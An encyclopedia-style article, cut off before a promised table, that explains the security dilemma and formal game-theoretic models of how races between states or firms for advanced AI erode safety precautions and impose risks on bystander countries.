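# Arms-race externalities of national gains in AI capability

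## The security dilemma and the costs that one state's gain puts on others

An arms-race externality is the added risk that one state's gain in capability creates for other states, directly or through the responses it provokes. The term comes from economics, where an externality is a harm or benefit to others that an actor does not count when making a choice, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Between states, the harm is mostly fear, because a new weapon or a better spying tool that makes its owner feel safer also gives everyone within reach a reason to worry.

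Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps that make one state more secure make others less secure, even if nobody intends harm. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has given it new practical importance because armed forces are adding the technology to much of what they already own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) listed tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines that could already detect targets and manoeuvre on their own, along with command centres and supply networks. The United States and China lead the field and distrust each other. The dilemma is central to whether progress by one of them harms the other, or harms countries with no part in their rivalry.

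### From Herz to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article. He argued that people or groups with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack, dominate or destroy them, so they gather power for protection. Their power frightens the others, who prepare for the worst in turn, and nobody feels safe enough to stop. His explanation does not rely on greed. Herz thought something like this had happened, at one level or another, in most periods of known history.

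The English historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at nearly the same idea at the same time. His essay *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* opens with nineteenth-century prophets who foresaw great wars of peoples without knowing which country would be the chief offender. If someone can predict a war without knowing who will be to blame, wickedness is probably not the whole explanation. Butterfield attributed the rest to fear and misunderstanding between governments that would have preferred peace. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts that in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations* he saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought that he carried "Christian charity almost to excess", since bad men do exist and do have power, and critics have made the same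 complaint about the theory ever since.

Most later writers use the version of the security dilemma that the American political scientist Robert Jervis worked out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis observed that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies. When Germany began building a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was directed against Britain, but the British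 tended to overlook the threat that the Royal Navy posed to German trade and colonies.

Up to this point, Jervis's argument is the same as Herz's, with better examples. Jervis also explained why the security dilemma is severe in some periods and barely matters in others, and he attributed most of the difference to two variables.

### Attack, defence and the four situations

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the technology of the time. Jervis splits it into two questions because the answers affect different dangers.

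Whether a build-up dies out depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that offsetting a dollar takes fifty cents and that each side spends enough to restore its old level of security. If one side adds 100 to its forces, the other adds 50, the first responds with 25, and the increases shrink until the two sides have added about 133 and 67 in total. If offsetting a dollar takes a dollar fifty instead, the increases grow from 100 to 150 to 225 and keep growing until one side runs out of money or goes to war.

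The other question is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. When striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted, because each knows that the other is making the same calculation. Europe before 1914 is the standard example. Bismarck's quick and easy victories had persuaded governments that attack was the stronger form of war, and both camps believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. In a crisis, the dilemma therefore depends on leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence, which can be badly wrong.

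The second variable is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only to keep what it has can show this by buying defensive arms. An aggressor has to buy offensive ones, which warns other states. Critics have long had good arguments against the distinction. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the interwar disarmament talks, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely protective, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once his country had fortified its western border, France could no longer come to the aid of Central Europe. Jervis accepts these points but thinks the distinction still holds in many cases. Fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and weapons that depend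 on surprise are almost always for attack.

Putting the two variables together gives four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | The worst case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. | The dilemma exists but is mild. A state's build-up adds more to its own security than it takes from others. |
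| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma in the strict sense, but aggression can succeed. Purchases of offensive arms give some warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Jervis puts the Europe of 1914 close to the top left, but adds that the available technology would have allowed something near the bottom right. Most of history belongs in the top right, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies that defend a state can also attack others.

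Nuclear weapons fit the table only if the usual offensive and defensive labels are swapped. Nobody can defend a city against them, so safety comes from a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used in reply. A weapon aimed at cities is therefore defensive, because a government would fire it only in retaliation, while a shield over a state's own cities is offensive, because it would let that state attack and escape the reply. Jervis considers submarine missiles close to ideal because one side's do not threaten the other's. Technology for finding submarines would remove this advantage by exposing the missiles to a first attack.

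AI probably belongs in the upper row. Software that finds weaknesses in computer networks helps a government both to repair its own networks and to exploit those of others, and secrecy hides which use it intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that present methods of assessing what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rival governments may therefore each conclude that it would win. Meserole argued in 2018 that outsiders do not know how a rival will use AI in battle, and know even less about how powerful that AI will become. He thought public demonstrations would help with the first problem, and cited a Chinese naval test of more than fifty drones, but there is no similarly easy way to show how powerful a country's AI will become.

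It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. Some analysts expect it to favour attackers, for example by helping them design new biological weapons. Others worry that it could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, and that even an AI far more capable than people would struggle to overcome them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) leave the question open in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They write that whether competition in military AI makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

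Sebastian Rosato doubts that the table matters much. His *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) defends structural realism, which explains states' behavior by the lack of any government above them. He holds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. The best evidence against him is the occasional bargain that worked. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that each could defend its home waters and neither could easily attack the other's. But the bargain did not last, and the two were at war less than twenty years later, in 1941, so a structural realist can fairly question how reassuring it is.

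### When firmness provokes and when weakness invites

Suppose a rival adds to its forces. Two models give opposite advice.

In the spiral model, the rival arms because it is frightened. Meeting its build-up with a bigger one confirms its fears, so it builds again, and both states end up poorer and in more danger. In the deterrence model, the rival wants something that belongs to someone else and is checking whether anyone will stop it. Restraint leads it to conclude that nobody will, which makes an attack more likely. A frightened state and a greedy one may buy the same weapons in the same year, so it can be hard to tell from a rival's purchases which model applies.

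Governments tend to make this worse by assuming that their own good intentions are obvious. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, at which Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the alliance. They compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of guilt. American views later softened, and by the mid-1970s 36 per cent of military officers in one survey saw Soviet motives as mainly defensive.

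Mistaking an aggressor for a frightened state has done more harm than the opposite mistake. British leaders came out of the First World War convinced that it had been an avoidable spiral, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis, who did more than anyone to make the spiral model respectable, says that this policy "helped destroy Europe". Understanding the security dilemma makes a government more likely to make this mistake.

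Two states that want only security, and that reason correctly from what they know, can still end up competing. Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, therefore describes the security dilemma in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Better information may not end every spiral. Glaser has also argued that arming is sometimes the right choice. If attack is easy, or the rival may well be greedy, a state that holds back could be worse off than one that joins the competition. This seems right, and it means that the costs a programme puts on others do not by themselves show that the government was foolish to start it. That also depends on what else the government could have done.

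### Two games

The two games below model the choice between holding back and racing for two states, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better. The order of the outcomes follows Jervis, but the numbers are only illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

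| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a state certain of the other's restraint would still gain by racing.

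The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, is a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a story in Rousseau in which hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
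| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Let *p* be that probability. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If a state caught holding back alone gets −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths, so A may race even though it prefers mutual restraint and thinks B will probably hold back. A also knows that B faces the same threshold, so even a small doubt can reinforce itself. This is why Jervis says that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

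The two dilemmas call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, inspection may be enough, because each side only needs to know that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs or the players have to meet again. If a single breach would end restraint for good, cheating in the table above gains one extra point now and loses one in every later round, so restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Breaking a large agreement into many small steps works on the same principle. This reasoning fails if one round could settle the matter permanently.

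People disagree about whether that exception applies to AI. A government faces a one-round prisoner's dilemma if it expects the first country with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work) to dominate the rest for good. It is much closer to a trust dilemma if it fears losing control of the technology and expects any lead to be brief because spies will copy the advances. Rendall and colleagues lean towards the second view and say that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. Formal models of AI races calculate how much safety each racer would give up.

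Neither table shows where the preferences come from, and officials sometimes overlook one of the possible outcomes. A British army memorandum of 1903 recommended building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money to end up where they started. As Jervis notes, the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

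### What the state does not count

In an invented example, a programme is worth 10 to the state that runs it but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost that state 500 and all states together 2,000. The state counts only its own expected loss, which is one per cent of 500, or 5, and proceeds for a net gain of 5. The expected loss to all states is one per cent of 2,000, or 20, so the externality borne by other states is 15. The programme leaves the world as a whole 10 worse off in expectation.

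The government in this example estimates the probability correctly and is cautious enough to cancel the programme if the added risk went above two percentage points, but a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would cancel it at half a point.

If a rival with the same stakes responds with the same programme, the risk of disaster rises by another percentage point. Each state now expects to lose 10 from disaster and gain 10 from its own programme, so both are back at zero. Neither wants to stop, since stopping alone would leave it at −5. Military advantages also tend to be worth less once a rival has matched them. If the programme's value drops from 10 to 8, both states end up at −2 and the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Meanwhile, countries that built nothing face an expected loss of 20.

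The externalities of a new capability can also be benefits, depending on what it lets its owner do and to whom. In the late 1950s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened silos, because a rival whose weapons can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each welcomed the other's rearmament.

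Much of the harm that states do to one another is the loss of safety margins, such as time to decide, testing before use, or spare defensive capacity. These margins keep an error from becoming a disaster.

The governments of 1914 lacked time, because armies that expected to win by mobilising first left diplomats only days to negotiate. Jervis observes that states with a "margin of time and error" can wait to see what a rival does and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. Kempkey and colleagues include shrinking decision times among five factors that recur across the routes they trace from smaller wars to catastrophe. Rivals partly share this margin, because a state that halves its rival's warning time makes its own safety depend on decisions the rival makes in half the time.

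Competitors in a technology race cut testing first, because skipping a test saves weeks and usually has no consequences. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to leave less time, money and staff for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people mean to give them. If a system fails and nobody can contain it within one country's borders, rivals can suffer even if they skipped no tests themselves.

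Spare defensive capacity serves as insurance. When Jervis wrote, the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and most of that bought backup systems in case others failed. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb was about how much spare capacity America had. Opponents of a crash programme thought it had enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country, while supporters thought catastrophe would be all but certain if Moscow got the bomb first. Spare capacity is also the capacity most likely to frighten others, because a state that nobody can hurt has fewer reasons to behave well. It helps everyone when it lets a state survive an attack without helping it to launch one.

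### Is it an arms race?

In the strict sense, an arms race is two rivals building up their forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argues that competition in AI is a security dilemma but not an arms race. The distinction is useful because fear of falling behind can push a military to field a system before it has finished testing it, whether or not its spending is rising.

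*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a British school of public policy, objects to the phrase "AI arms race" on economic grounds. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that one country's gain from its spread is not another's loss. It suggests that people have mistaken a fight for market share between a few American and Chinese companies for a contest between nations. It says the metaphor harms other countries because it makes national policy look like a choice of sides, when their task is to find a secure place in supply chains that cross many borders. Components moving through such chains make up about two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods.

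This argument is more persuasive about growth than about war. Trade has never reliably prevented war. Jervis notes that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War. A middle power also remains at risk even if it refuses to see AI development as a race. In the invented example above, the countries that built nothing still expected to lose 20.

The states said to be racing may also not be racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and to them China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to American sources. But they warn that if the story takes hold, China may feel that it has to race after all. On this account, talk of a race is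 itself an externality that takes little effort to produce.

In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tested whether arms races between states that were already rivals were linked to conflict. Studying only rivals partly avoids overstating the link, which can happen when the comparison includes friendly countries that neither race nor fight. They found that arms races went with a higher likelihood of both militarised disputes and war. If arming reliably deterred attack, disputes at least should have become rarer.

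The finding counts against the simplest form of the deterrence model, but it does not show that the arming caused the wars. Governments arm when they expect trouble, sometimes correctly. Glaser's argument applies here because a dangerous situation can produce both the race and the war, and a state that stayed out of the race might have fared worse. Statistics on past races also rely on things historians can count, such as soldiers and military budgets, and neither may change when a government gains an advantage through software.

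## A model of how racing lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. It examines how much safety competitors would give up to finish first. The competitors are teams, which could be companies or countries, and the model does not include soldiers or budgets. The paper began as a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

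Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how fast it could build a powerful AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone, including the winner. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome.

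A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### What the leader does with its lead

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *D*. The laggard would then have a chance of about *s* − *D* of avoiding disaster, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader if

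*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can prevent this by choosing *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without spelling out the laggard's choice, and so do Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, who restate the model before extending it.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, but it gets the same payoff (half of 0.6) by staying behind. If the leader chose a higher level, the laggard would cut its own safety to win. The table gives the risk of disaster for three leads.

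| Size of the lead | Risk at an enmity of 1 | Risk at an enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 90% | 80% |
| **0.3** | 70% | 40% |
| **0.5** | 50% | 0% |

These percentages are high because the model assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Few people believe that about any real project, so the percentages are not forecasts. If taking no precautions brought only a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the same leads would give risks of 18, 14 and 10 per cent at an enmity of 1, in the same order as before. But halving enmity would no longer help, because recklessness would be so much less dangerous that a laggard would take fewer precautions than the leader even with less to gain from winning.

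### Who gains and who bears the risk

The same gain in capability can harm or help countries outside the race, depending on who makes it. When the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, a third country that only wants to avoid disaster faces a 70 per cent risk of one. If the laggard improves by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the leader improves by 0.2 instead, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent.

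Both teams have the same preferences, so the leader's character is not the reason. If the laggard overtook its rival and built a lead of 0.5, the risk would also be 50 per cent. But the teams would be level as it caught up, and neither could then take any precautions without falling behind.

Catching up can even hurt the team that does it. At an enmity of 0.5, a laggard that is 0.3 behind gets 0.3, as in the example above. If it closes the gap to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the laggard gets only 0.1. To get more than 0.3, the laggard has to overtake the leader and pull more than 0.15 ahead. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing while it is behind, so it has no reason not to catch up, and bystanders bear the added risk.

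Both teams would gain from a deal in which the leader wins with full precautions. At an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. The race therefore makes safety lower than is best for the two teams, even without considering countries outside the race. But a laggard that has seen the leader slow down can win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get from the deal.

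*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) finds a related safety shortfall in ordinary markets, where there is no single prize. AI makes work cheap, but checking it still takes human time. Firms therefore gain by deploying unchecked systems, while society bears the hidden risk. The paper's remedies include making firms liable for the damage, but no court can reliably hold a great power liable.

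### When a lead buys caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave room for caution. This holds in the Armstrong model, which also provides the simplest case for export controls, because slowing the laggard by 0.2 allows as much caution as speeding up the leader by 0.2.

How much caution a lead allows depends on how long the precautions take. If complete precautions would take a year and the leader is three months ahead, *D* is 0.25 and the risk at an enmity of 1 is still 75 per cent. This calculation assumes that each month of safety work removes the same amount of risk. If the first few weeks catch the worst problems, a short lead reduces risk more than the model implies. If some essential problem takes the whole year to solve, a short lead may barely reduce risk at all.

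The leader also has to know how far ahead it is for its rival's capability to affect its caution. When each team knows only its own capability, the formula changes, and with two teams and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level is half its own capability. A leader with a capability of 0.8 then chooses a safety level of 0.4 whether its rival is at 0.1 or 0.7. A rival's hidden weakness therefore does not make the leader more careful, and a rival that catches up in secret does not make it less careful.

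The model's most doubtful assumption is that capabilities are fixed, so the laggard cannot spend more, steal the leader's work or attack its data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a real laggard would steal or attack if it believed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The laggard keeps pace if its spies can get into the leader's project, and may attack before the project is finished if they cannot. It has less reason to attack if it thinks it can win, but it will only think so if the race is close, and then the leader has no time to spare for safety.

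Finally, the leader in the model can use its lead only for safety. Once it is sure of winning, extra precautions protect its prize without reducing its chance of winning, so it takes as many as it can. A real government might prefer to extend the lead or to deploy half-tested systems. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds when the lead is visible, hard to steal or destroy, and large compared with the time precautions take, and when the government that holds it wants to use it for safety. A narrow American lead is a much weaker reason to expect caution.

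### How much the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, so when μ is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas and averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

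| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position sees only a small chance that cutting safety will change who wins, whereas two teams that know they are nearly level also know that any cut could decide the race. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the danger comes from races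 in which every team is weak. When teams know every team's capability, the danger comes from races in which the top two are close.

The paper's footnotes describe the case of total ignorance as fairly realistic, because researchers in 2013 knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That case is less realistic now that companies publish test scores with each new model.

Extra teams add danger mainly because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With μ = 1, the average lead is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. A country that enters the race can therefore raise the risk for everyone else even if it never wins. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because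 only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams is usually the better policy.

The results on information complicate arms control, which normally relies on openness. Inspectors make restraint easier when they confirm that a project is following agreed precautions, but if they also reveal that two projects are equally advanced, they could set off the race they were meant to prevent. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

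### Adding luck and time

In the Armstrong model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this rule with one that allows for luck. If two states have scores of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent, which is hardly worth the danger. If *m* is 10, it rises to 73 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

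They also overturn part of the warning about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut it. Unless the race is highly decisive, the second effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The wartime race for the atomic bomb shows why it can matter to know that a rival is behind. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail.

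It is hard to say which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology extends existing methods than when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. The older warning about information probably applies if larger versions of today's systems are enough to reach superintelligence, but sharing information looks safer if someone has to discover a new method.

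Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's work can cause a disaster too, each state's precautions partly protect the other, so each is tempted to rely on its rival's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the influence over safety grows. A leak from a biological weapons laboratory, for example, can start an epidemic whether or not the laboratory's owner is ahead. In 1979 such a leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk caused an anthrax outbreak.

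*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time. In each period, two states decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose a weaker but safer version. Knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, their results agree with the Armstrong model that the shared risk rises if the laggard catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up lowers the risk instead. Such a laggard can win only by gambling on a version it does not understand, and it is willing to do so, but it no longer needs the gamble if it catches up.

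The two models give different results because they differ on whether the laggard ever takes the gamble. In the Armstrong model it never does, because the leader sees the threat and cuts its own safety just enough to remove it. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the laggard sometimes does take it. Keeping a hostile and capable rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it draw level. Stafford and colleagues illustrate the role of enmity with the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to match it, but Russia might.

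Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so no state will use it. If research lowers the chance to 10 per cent and a state then decides to use the system, the actual risk rises from zero to 10 per cent. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states were willing to use the more dangerous version anyway.

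### Making defeat less costly

Since the leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, lowering enmity raises safety just as lengthening the lead does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues calculate the effect of a windfall clause, under which competing firms promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI.

Suppose that enmity is 1, the lead is 0.3, and both firms pledge half the prize to causes that they regard as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The formulas then give an effective enmity of 0.625. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3, which cuts the risk of disaster from 70 to 52 per cent. Although the leader gives away half of what it wins, its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.38 because a disaster is less likely, and the loser gains too. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain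 most from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous.

States could in principle make a similar bargain over access to the technology or its benefits. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winning firm may become powerful enough to ignore the courts. A state that gains a decisive military advantage would have even less reason to keep its promise. The scheme works best when the winner would still need the losers.

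### Which game describes the race

Lowering enmity or sharing the prize would be less urgent if both sides already preferred mutual restraint to winning. Aschenbrenner thinks they do not, and wrote in 2024 that if the race is tight, any arms control around superintelligence "seems extremely unstable", because either side could break out of the agreement and gain a permanent advantage. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman hold that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to.

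A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the dispute to one threshold for the probability of disaster. Let winning be worth *W*, a disaster −*L*, and restraint by both sides zero. A state that races alone, with a probability *q* of disaster, has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qL*. If *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*), racing alone is worse than mutual restraint and the race is a trust dilemma. If *q* is below that threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 50 per cent when a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent when it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent when it is 99 times as bad.

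This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, which is surprising because most advocates of racing talk about the fear of losing. The severity of a loss affects only how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

In the RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost of *c*. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of coming first, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

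(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. A shared cost of 10 therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 40 makes mutual caution stable.

Once one country has accelerated, the other adds nothing to *c* by doing the same, so it is always better off accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to *c* among those that later work could change. In the example, if the second country's racing added more than 24 to each country's expected cost, that country would be better off staying careful even while its rival raced.

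They also let the race run over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends the game. As in other repeated games, the threat of a lasting race can then deter cheating if both sides do better under mutual caution in the meantime. That threat weakens as AGI seems closer, so a deal is easier to keep while both sides think AGI is far away. Shared risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation, according to *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study.

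A prisoner's dilemma thus requires a large prize and a small shared risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that a large prize would bring large risks. For superintelligence to give one state a decisive military advantage, its abilities would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, leaving almost no time to work out how to control it. The prospect of such a jump would also give rivals a reason to attack beforehand, and the superintelligence would give whoever controlled it within the winning state enough power to overthrow that state's democracy. If progress is gradual, control is easier, but rivals can keep up, so the prize is smaller.

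This is a good argument against racing for a decisive advantage, but it does not show how large the risk is. Someone could agree that a bigger prize brings more danger and still think the danger is small enough to accept. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear is enough to make a state go ahead. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If inspection could bring the 20 per cent down to 5, the same government would hold back.

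They think inspection does not need to be perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back too. But this threshold is low because the payoffs treat defeat as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −9, the required chance would be more than one in two. Their own premise that the loser would be at the winner's mercy fits the larger number better.

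Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be an exception, since its huge data centres would be easy to see and separate from most civilian AI. That seems optimistic because the companies closest to the frontier sell their most capable models to the public. Katzke and Futerman concede that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

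*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the dispute over the two games with the question of who is ahead. In its model, each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or to pause and take full precautions. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows a disaster to be worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part in deciding who wins (a setting of 0.1 in the paper's notation).

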